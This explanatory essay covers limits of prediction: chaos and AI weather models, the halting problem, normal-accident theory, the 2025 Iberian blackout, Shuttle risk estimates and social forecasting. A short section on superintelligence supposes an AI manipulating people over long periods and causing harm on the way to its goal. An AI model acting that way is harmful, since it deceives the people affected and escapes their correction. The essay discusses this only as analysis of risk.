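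The argument depends on the atmosphere moving at many scales. Errors in the position and strength of a large low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. These small-scale errors then spread to the larger scales.

Palmer gives an example. Suppose a weather model can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead, and its only fault is that it treats the air inside each box of its grid as uniform. The forecasters buy a bigger computer and halve the width of the boxes. If errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast, this adds three and a half days to the horizon instead of seven. The next halving adds half as much again, and so on:

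7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Even infinitely many improvements would only double the original horizon, because here *λ* rises as *δ*₀ falls. In the formula above, *λ* was fixed, so a smaller *δ*₀ always extended the horizon.

Nobody knows whether this limit follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Palmer notes that the question is related to an unsolved problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize.

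The well-known two-week limit on weather forecasts is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. They also note that Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model was too simple to estimate the limit. More detailed simulations have since put it at about 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.

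Today's weather forecasts have not yet reached this limit. According to Sidik (2023), in *AI meets its match*, errors in measuring the atmosphere are still so large that the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors, hardly matters by comparison. Forecasters can therefore still predict further ahead by measuring the atmosphere more accurately.

### Do AI models show that the limit is wrong?

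AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving physics equations, and they now match or beat the best physics-based models at forecasting up to two weeks ahead. This has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be forecast, because the AI models don't seem to have a butterfly effect. When Selz and Craig ran one several times from almost identical starting states for *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), the differences between the runs grew only slowly.

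Selz and Craig later repeated the test on six AI models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They shrank the usual uncertainty in the starting state to a thousandth of its size and measured how fast the forecasts diverged. In their most detailed physics-based model, the energy of the differences in wind grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours. None of the AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth at all, as if better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Others showed it only because of numerical noise in the computation, and in two of them it disappeared when the researchers switched to a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI models built to give probabilities also have difficulty capturing the rapid early growth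 of very small errors.

Selz and Craig conclude that physics-based models are the better guide to how far ahead weather can be forecast. Coarser versions of their physics-based model gave a limit of about 12–13 days, though the exact number depends on how much error the user will tolerate.

Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that the AI models may be right. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state in an AI model called GraphCast until its forecast fitted the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33. They argue that if small errors destroyed all predictability within two weeks, no starting state should have produced such forecasts.

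One objection is that the researchers were fitting the forecasts to weather that had already happened. They could adjust millions of numbers for each forecast, although that is only about 1.6% of the numbers in the 32 days of weather that the longest runs had to match. They also tested the adjusted starting states in a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, whose error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. This suggests that the objection is partly right, since much of the adjustment apparently compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

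*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), a follow-up by Vonich and Hakim, weakened their case further. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state, so you can't tell from a good fit whether the starting state or the model caused the error. Adjusting the model separately for each day raised the reduction to 87%, but with so much freedom the method may just be fitting one particular stretch of weather. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit.

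A limit of roughly two weeks on weather forecasting still seems more likely than one of a month or more, but most of the evidence comes from computer models, since nobody can rerun the real atmosphere from a slightly different starting state. Whichever is right, the 30-day result doesn't let anyone forecast further ahead yet, because Vonich and Hakim found the right starting states by using the weather that came afterwards.

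### Programs that nobody can check in advance

A computer program can be unpredictable even to someone who knows its starting state exactly. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. A programmer could write a few lines of code that test every odd number in turn and stop at the first perfect one. Mathematicians have never found an odd perfect number or proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether this program would ever stop.

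In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This question is known as the halting problem. Suppose a program called Checker could always answer it correctly. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, that runs Checker on Contrary's own code. Contrary would run forever if Checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if Checker predicted that it would run forever. Checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

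Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of a program's input and output that some programs have and others lack, such as printing the number 7. To find out whether some program *P* ever stops, a programmer could write a second program that runs *P*, hides its output, and then prints 7. The second program prints 7 only if *P* stops. A method that could always tell whether a program prints 7 would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies if the last step deletes a file or sends an email.

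These theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for every possible program, but they don't show that any particular program is unpredictable. A one-line program that prints 7 is easy to predict. In a far harder case, engineers proved that the core of the seL4 operating system meets its specification. The theorems also allow a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and a cautious company could refuse to run any program that gets that answer.

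The proofs also assume that programs can have unlimited time and memory. If a program has to finish within a million steps, you can find out what it does with a given input by running it. An AI language model performs a limited number of operations for each piece of text it produces, so the halting problem doesn't prevent anyone from working out its next word. Predicting what it will do with every possible input is still very hard, because there are far too many inputs to try.

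Even a program that is certain to stop may have no shortcut to its result. Astronomers can use a formula to calculate the date of an eclipse in 2100 without following the Moon through every orbit until then. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems have no such formula, so learning their state after a million steps takes about a million steps of work. He called this computational irreducibility. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change colour at each step according to the colours of their neighbours.

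For most systems that people describe as irreducible, nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. Even without one, a forecast is possible, though it takes a lot of computation. Someone with a faster computer can run a copy of the system and see the result first.

### Yampolskiy's argument about AI

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to prove that people can't consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. He reasons that if a person could predict every decision of a superintelligent system, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system. But the system is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

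This proof doesn't depend on the halting problem or Rice's theorem, and it would hold even if every program were certain to stop. It assumes that the person has no help. Someone with a copy of the system and the same inputs could learn its next decision by running the copy, even if they couldn't reach that decision alone.

The proof also applies only to predicting every decision. A weak chess player can't predict all of a grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could would play equally well. But the weak player can predict some, such as an obvious recapture of a queen, and can be almost certain who will win. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts of an AI system's behaviour can do better than chance.

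He still has a point about safety, because someone who knows that a system will reach its goal, but not how, can't rule out harm along the way. How serious this risk is depends on the particular system and on how well people can test it, and a proof about all superintelligent systems can't establish either of those.

### What remains predictable

A system's averages often stay predictable even when its details don't. In the example of multiplying by ten, a five-digit measurement of the starting number isn't enough to forecast the hundredth number, but for almost any starting number, the average over many steps is close to 0.5.

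Climate can be predicted much further ahead than weather. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than guesses based on a place's past climate, according to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023). Nobody can say now whether it will rain in Madrid on 15 July next year, but that day will almost certainly be hotter than 15 January. July is hotter because of the angle of the sun, which doesn't depend on the exact state of the air today. Climate scientists can likewise estimate the effect of extra carbon dioxide on average temperatures without forecasting the weather on any particular day.

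Forecasters can also estimate how unpredictable the weather is at a given moment. They typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If the results stay close together, they can be fairly confident. If the results spread out, the share that produce rain gives them a probability. Palmer reports that some aid agencies now send supplies before a disaster when the forecast probability passes a threshold, where they used to wait until the disaster happened.

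Coarse-graining means describing a system by averages or totals and dropping the detail. It can work even for systems that seem to have no shortcut to prediction. In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found coarse-grained rules for cellular automata in each of Wolfram's classes, including an automaton that can, in principle, carry out any computation a computer can.

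The cellular automaton that Wolfram numbered 146 produces a disordered pattern from a random start, but some of its behaviour is easy to predict. A cell will be black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it will be white. Suppose we divide the cells into groups of three, look only at every third step, and record only whether each group is completely black. A group will be completely black three steps later only if it and the groups on both sides are completely black now. This simpler rule is exact, and it means that a solid black region loses one group from each end every three steps.

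But the simpler rule leaves out almost everything. In a random start, one group in eight is all black, and at the next coarse-grained step only one in 512 is. Soon no group is all black, and from then on the coarse-grained forecast is correct but useless, while the cells keep changing in a disordered way. Coarse-graining helps only if the quantities it can predict are the ones someone wants to know.

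Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that coarse-graining, or leaving out fine detail, explains both why AI weather models are so accurate and why they lack a butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors. They trained AI models on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables, which represent large weather systems, and 256 fast ones. Models trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Models trained on the full data reproduced the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

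They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather. The version that steps forward a day at a time gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the hourly version gave them for only 2.0 days, and small errors grew much faster in it. Part of this gap may arise because the hourly version reuses its own output 24 times for each day it forecasts, so its mistakes have more chances to build up. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that the coarser models learn the average effect of small-scale motion on large weather systems without the errors that small-scale motion produces. They also ask whether the missing detail is why AI models have trouble with unprecedented extreme weather.

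Some chaotic systems don't even have predictable averages. Heninger and Johnson describe systems whose statistics change unpredictably over time, and others that settle into different patterns depending on how they start. Human societies may have both problems, and people may make them worse by copying one another.

### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew the position of everything in the universe and all the forces acting on it. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos would defeat even a superintelligence, a mind with as much computing power as it likes but still subject to the laws of physics. It could never measure the starting state perfectly, and each improvement in precision would extend its forecasts by less than one might hope. AI Impacts, the research group that published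 this essay and the one on pinball, says such predictions have a low skill ceiling.

Heninger and Johnson think this could apply to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably impossible to predict. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods. But they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

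Critics accept the mathematics but reject the inference that being unable to predict a system means being unable to act effectively in it. Heninger claims in the pinball essay that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. But the same essay describes how professionals get high scores by catching the ball with the flippers, sending it up ramps that reliably return it, and avoiding the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. A superintelligence could likewise choose plans that don't depend on chaotic events.

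It could also correct errors as they appear. Suppose a player could steer the ball with a magnet after each bounce. If each bounce multiplies the error by five and the magnet then brings it back to one millimetre, the error never exceeds five millimetres, however long the game lasts. Without the magnet, even a player who launched the ball with atomic precision could not predict its path beyond about 12 bounces. People balance a broom on one hand the same way, by watching it and constantly moving their hand, without predicting where it would fall.

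Steering a chaotic system requires seeing errors quickly and pushing back hard enough to correct them, which nobody can do with a hurricane. Chaos remains a serious obstacle to any plan that must run for a long time without correction. But humans face the same obstacle and still manage to plan, so an AI system could gain a large advantage over them without predicting anything that physics makes unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson themselves say that there are undoubtedly many tasks in which a superintelligence could far outperform people.

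Steering also makes a system easier for other people to forecast, if they know the goal of the steering. A spectator can't predict the path of a ball bouncing freely between the disks, but can safely predict that a player with a good magnet will keep it in play. A spectator who didn't know the player's goal would find it much harder to predict where the ball would end up.

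## Why do engineered systems surprise the people who built them?

Engineers generally add valves, alarms and backup pumps to a machine to correct errors as they appear, which usually makes its behaviour easy to forecast. The surprises tend to be accidents in which several parts fail together, or react to one another in a way nobody had considered.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are bound to have such accidents because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers didn't intend and the operators can't see at the time. Tight coupling means that there is little slack. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a page on a US government patient safety site, describes tightly coupled processes as ones that must finish within a certain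 time once started. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, although they may be very rare.

He sorted technologies and organisations by both properties:

| | Simple, visible interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

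When part of a dam fails, nobody can isolate the fault, but everyone can see what is happening. Universities have many unexpected interactions, but Perrow points out that they can find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a bad decision. Only systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling combine confusing faults with too little time to work them out. Perrow thought that such systems also need contradictory kinds of management. Operators need the freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but tight coupling requires central control because one operator's actions immediately affect the others.

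His main case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Three emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left two valves closed, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down. The relief valve then stuck open. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

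Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Meanwhile, the gauge that operators used to judge the amount of water in the reactor gave a misleadingly high reading, because steam was pushing water up towards it. The operators reacted sensibly to this reading. They feared that there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily make a system safer. Perrow argued that warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986, for example, began during a test of a new safety system.

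### More combinations than anyone can test

Suppose a plant has 1,000 components, each of which either works or fails, and engineers need ten minutes to test each case.

| Components that fail together | Number of cases | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 7 days |
| Two | 499,500 | 9.5 years |
| Three | 166,167,000 | about 3,200 years |

A system with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs of components (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2) and about 166 million triples (1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ 6). If each component can stick open, stick closed or react too slowly, each pair can fail in nine combinations, which makes about 4.5 million for all the pairs. The number of combinations also grows quickly in software and in AI agents that can use many tools in any order.

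Engineers get around this by assuming that most components don't affect each other. If they divide the plant into ten separate groups of 100 components, only 49,500 pairs lie within a group, and they can skip the other 450,000. This works well for a machine whose parts really are separate. But if two pumps in different groups draw power through the same cable duct, a fire in the duct will stop both pumps, a combination that nobody tested.

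The N-1 rule for power grids covers only the first row of the table, the loss of a single element. On 4 July 2025, a broken wire put a 400-kilovolt line in the Czech Republic out of service. The grid could cope with that loss, but a couple of minutes later generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly and other lines became overloaded, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026).

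### Multiplying small probabilities

Since engineers can't test every combination of failures, they calculate how likely the dangerous ones are. If a plant has two backup pumps and each fails one time in 100 when needed, the chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. This is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one pump failing doesn't make the other more likely to fail.

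Now suppose that once in 1,000 demands, something disables both pumps at once, such as a flood, a bad batch of oil or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. The chance of losing both is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011,

which is about eleven times the first estimate. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A third pump would cut the calculated risk to one in a million if the failures were independent, but with the shared cause it would only cut the real risk from about 1 in 909 to 1 in 999. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island had this weakness, since two closed valves made all three useless.

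Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. Each pump now fails in about 1.1% of tests instead of 1%, a difference that would take many thousands of tests to detect. If the plant tested both pumps together every month, it would see a joint failure about once every 76 years.

Engineers allow for common causes, often by assuming that some fraction of each component's failures will also affect its twin. Without better data, they may set this fraction at about a tenth, which gives roughly the right answer for the two pumps. But the fraction has to come from past failures, so it can be far too low for a new design or a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet.

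### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

The US government's Reactor Safety Study (1975), led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, applied this method to whole nuclear plants. His team listed the chains of failures that could end in a melted core, multiplied the probabilities along each chain, and added the results. They estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year for the two American designs they examined. The Three Mile Island accident happened less than four years later, when American plants had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. If the estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown by then was only about 2.5%.

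The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate implies about one meltdown. Five large reactors have melted down in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in 2011. Some smaller early reactors also suffered partial meltdowns. The estimate looks too low by a factor of three to five, but this isn't conclusive, because three or more accidents would happen by chance about 8% of the time when one is expected, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the study didn't cover.

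Fukushima is harder to excuse because its reactors closely resembled one of the two designs in the study. Three meltdowns at one site within days would be practically impossible if meltdowns were independent, but a single tsunami caused all three by flooding the plant's backup power supplies.

A review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis had already concluded in 1978 that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities, though the panel couldn't tell whether they were too high or too low. The study was more useful for comparing risks. It found that small leaks and human errors were more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. The accident at Three Mile Island involved both a small leak and human error.

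Forecasts of the Space Shuttle's safety disagreed far more widely. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

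NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, or about one every 68 flights. The chance of losing two or more was about 39% if the engineers' estimate was right, and less than one in a million if the managers' was. The engineers may also have been too optimistic, since NASA later calculated that the earliest flights had a risk of roughly 1 in 10.

The shuttle's flight record in 1986 was too short to support the managers' estimate that the risk of failure was 1 in 100,000. If the chance of failure on each flight is *p*, the chance of *N* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, so after *N* flights without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. NASA had completed 24 shuttle flights before *Challenger*'s last, which was consistent with a risk as high as 1 in 8. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 100,000 would have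 taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

The *Challenger* accident also had a shared cause. Each joint in the booster rockets had two rubber seals, so that the second could hold if the first failed, but the cold on the morning of the launch had stiffened both. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and on one flight it burned a third of the way through a seal. Feynman complained that NASA had taken this to mean a safety factor of three. The designers hadn't expected any burning, so he thought the burning showed that they didn't understand the joint.

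### Ninety seconds in Spain

The final investigation of the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 produced 472 pages of evidence, which makes it a good case for comparing what operators had modelled with what happened. The main problem was voltage. Grids carry reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between generators, lines and machines without doing useful work. Voltage rises when equipment supplies reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it. Lightly loaded lines supply it, so voltage tends to be high on sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand and less power flows through the main grid.

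Grid operators simulate voltages a day ahead, using forecast demand, planned generation and the layout of the network, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). Red Eléctrica, the Spanish operator, scheduled ten power stations to control voltage on 28 April. Strategic Energy, a trade publication, reports that one broke down the day before and the operator didn't replace it. That left fewer large voltage-controlling generators running than on any other day that year, according to EPRI. The plan also depended on the remaining stations controlling voltage as required, because Red Eléctrica says it always assumes that all plants comply with the rules. The operators calculated that the grid met the N-1 rule throughout the morning, according to Digital Substation, another trade publication.

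ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of slides for the press, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators stop the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises the voltage. |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb. Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. |
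| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW). |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces start to disconnect (928 MW). |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects. |

Each disconnection helped cause others because of how Spain regulated renewable plants. The rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they generated, whatever the voltage. A plant that generated 100 MW and absorbed 20 units of reactive power, for example, would absorb only 10 after halving its output. Plants therefore pushed the voltage up whenever they generated less. A plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power altogether, which raised the voltage for its neighbours and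 made them more likely to disconnect.

There was also little room for error. Most of Europe runs its 400-kilovolt lines at no more than 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed 435. According to Power Magazine, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, and some disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. Operators had switched off some of their equipment for absorbing reactive power minutes before, when the voltage was low, and had to reconnect it by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the equipment's capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E.

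The emergency defences worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. Their designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation, when the right response is to cut off some customers automatically. Cutting off customers doesn't fix excess voltage, and EPRI notes that it can make the problem worse by reducing the load on the lines.

Most of these weaknesses were known beforehand. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, voltage in south-western Spain rose by about 20 kilovolts in under two minutes, passing 440 kilovolts at some points and causing disconnections. Red Eléctrica had already identified the gap in the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) by UKERC, a British energy research centre. UKERC argues that the conditions on the day of the blackout should not have been unexpected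 or unmanageable. Power Magazine reports that the investigators found causes very similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe.

Much of the failure to foresee the blackout therefore seems to have come from ignorance that people could have reduced. In the investigators' simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But even someone who knew each weakness might not have known that they would combine within 90 seconds, and some facts weren't available to anyone. Operators couldn't see what small rooftop solar systems were doing, for example. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) points out that even after eleven months, the investigators couldn't explain why some generators had disconnected, because the owners had no recordings of the fault.

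The parties also disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica blames power plants for breaking the rules. Two Spanish power companies paid for EPRI's review, which draws attention to Red Eléctrica's planning. The official investigators found problems on both sides and left liability for others to decide.

### Can good organisations prevent these accidents?

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. On a carrier, jets land within a minute or so of each other on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. The researchers found that crews trained constantly, checked each other's work and rewarded people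 for reporting their own mistakes. Orders came from the top in routine work, but in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even junior sailors could stop a landing.

This directly answers Perrow's claim that an organisation can't combine central control with the freedom to improvise. But the research started with organisations that already had good records. Without a comparison group that had accidents, we can't tell whether the first group's habits kept it safe. Carriers and nuclear plants also spend far more on training and spare staff than most businesses could afford.

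In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the record to support the optimists, since there had never been an accidental nuclear war, but he found a long list of near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned this alarm into the signal for pilots to take off in jets armed with nuclear missiles, and an officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, though one could also argue that this incident supports the optimists, because people caught the error in time.

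Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no way of measuring complexity or coupling. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made this criticism in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), and also argued that the theory explains only a small share of accidents. If a system runs safely for decades, a supporter can say that the accident is still to come, or that the system was less complex than it looked. Perrow placed power grids among the systems with relatively simple interactions. A supporter could reclassify them as complex after the 2025 blackout, but the theory can't predict accidents if systems are classified only after the accidents happen.

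Even the accident at Three Mile Island may have been foreseeable. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. Operators there also misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the fault within about twenty minutes, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at the manufacturer warned his colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

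Together, these cases support a weaker version of Perrow's claim. Nobody can list all the dangerous combinations in advance, so some accidents will surprise the people in charge. But many accidents have close precedents, and an organisation that looks for precedents can prevent some of them.

### How flying became safe

Airlines have gone furthest in learning this way. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that the risk of death on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Aircraft became much more complex over the same period, and an aircraft in flight is about as tightly coupled as a system can be.

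Engineers make systems safer partly by learning from failures they did not foresee. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, had passed a test in which engineers pressurised a section of fuselage about 18,000 times. In 1954, two Comets broke up in the air after roughly 1,300 and 900 flights. Investigators put another Comet in a water tank, pressurised it repeatedly until it split, and traced the problem to metal fatigue. The original test had overstated the fuselage's durability because engineers had first loaded the same section well beyond normal pressure, which happened to make it more resistant to fatigue. Later designers knew to avoid both the weakness and the faulty test.

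Airlines can learn like this because they make tens of millions of flights a year, so even a very rare fault soon shows up. Flight recorders often survive a crash, and investigators publish what they find. Since 1976, American pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which lets the industry study problems that haven't yet killed anyone. An accident may kill hundreds of people, but the rest of the fleet survives and becomes safer. Perrow accepted that some systems improve with experience, and thought air traffic control had become less complex and less tightly coupled.

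New designs can still surprise their builders. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed because software relying on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the fault and correct it within seconds. The first crash cast doubt on this assumption, but regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second.

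The nuclear industry can't learn from meltdowns the way airlines learn from crashes, because meltdowns are too costly and too rare. After Three Mile Island, American plant owners set up an institute to inspect plants and share reports of minor faults, so that news of an event like the one at Davis-Besse would reach every control room. No American power reactor has melted down since. But even at the meltdown rate estimated in the Reactor Safety Study, there would be about an 80% chance of no meltdowns in the roughly 4,000 reactor-years since then, so this record is only weak evidence that the institute has made plants safer.

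## Why are institutions and societies hard to forecast?

Every society has only one history to learn from, whereas airlines can learn from tens of millions of flights a year. Nobody can rerun 2008 under different conditions to see whether the financial crisis would still have happened. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (Helbing and Balietti, 2010) lists this among the features that make social systems harder to study than physical ones. It adds that observers are part of the society they study and change it, and that a society's rules may change over time, unlike the laws of physics.

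### Eight versions of the same music chart

The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found a way to rerun history on a small scale. In Music Lab, an online experiment published in 2006, more than 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Visitors in an independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

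The same songs ranked very differently from one world to another. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. The independent group's favourite songs rarely did badly and its least favourite rarely did well, but the songs in between could rank almost anywhere. Each world had only about 700 visitors, so their charts would have differed a little by chance. But the worlds differed more than random halves of the independent group did, and more still when the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs ranked by downloads.

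A few early downloads made a song look popular, which attracted more downloads. Those early downloads might depend on who happened to visit first, so even someone who knew the quality of every song and the listeners' average taste couldn't have predicted the chart in a particular world.

### How much of success is luck?

Outside an experiment, we see only one of the possible worlds. Martin and colleagues tried to work out how much luck matters from that one. They divide the causes of success, *S*, into skill and luck. Skill, *Q*, covers any stable quality of a person or product, and luck covers all the randomness that doesn't depend on skill. They then define *F* as the share of the variation in success that remains among things of equal skill:

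*F* = E[Var(*S*|*Q*)] / Var(*S*) = 1 − *R*².

Var(*S*) is the overall variance in success, and E[Var(*S*|*Q*)] is the average variance among things with the same *Q*. The *R*² is what a perfect model would achieve if it were given everyone's exact skill and the average success that each level of skill brings.

Suppose two good songs sell 60 and 100 copies, and two poor songs sell 20 and 60. Someone who knows only whether a song is good or poor should guess the average for its type, 80 for a good song and 40 for a poor one. The squared errors then add up to 1,600, compared with 3,200 for always guessing the overall average of 60. *F* is therefore 0.5, and no forecast based on quality alone can have an R² above 0.5.

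Martin and colleagues looked for such a ceiling in 852 million tweets with links to popular English-language websites, posted by 51 million users in February 2015. They trained models on the first three weeks, then predicted how many retweets each tweet from the last week would get. Models that used only information about the content, including how well the same link had done before, had an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets for the user's last 200 tweets raised this to 0.42, or 0.48 for the 183 million tweets with complete data. Other information helped little, and the user's past success alone predicted retweets almost as well as all the information together.

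They also simulated a network of 7 million users, in which each person who received a "product" passed it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability. Because they could start the same product from the same user 1,000 times, they could measure directly how accurate a forecast could be. When all products were equally infectious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions could reach an R² of about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% between products, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, probably because the more infectious products spread much less predictably. Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge also greatly reduced accuracy. In one set of runs, raising the error in the forecaster's estimate of infectiousness from 20% to 30% cut the R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

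In the Twitter study, accuracy levelled off far below 1 even though the researchers kept adding information. This supports the idea of an inherent limit, but it shows only that those particular facts added little. Martin and colleagues accept that other data or models might do better. They had no record, for example, of which followers were looking at their phones when a tweet appeared. The simulation can't establish whether real sharing has an inherent limit either, because its designers made every step of the spread random, which guaranteed a maximum accuracy below 1. It shows how low that maximum would be if people really shared links in that way.

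### Predicting the lives of 4,000 children

Governments have more reason to predict what will happen to people than what will happen to tweets. Social workers, for example, have to judge which children are at risk. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results came out in 2020, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families, including the child's grades and whether the family would be evicted. According to Xu and colleagues, the teams could see data only up to age nine, from a study that had followed more than 4,000 families since the child's birth. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had kept secret.

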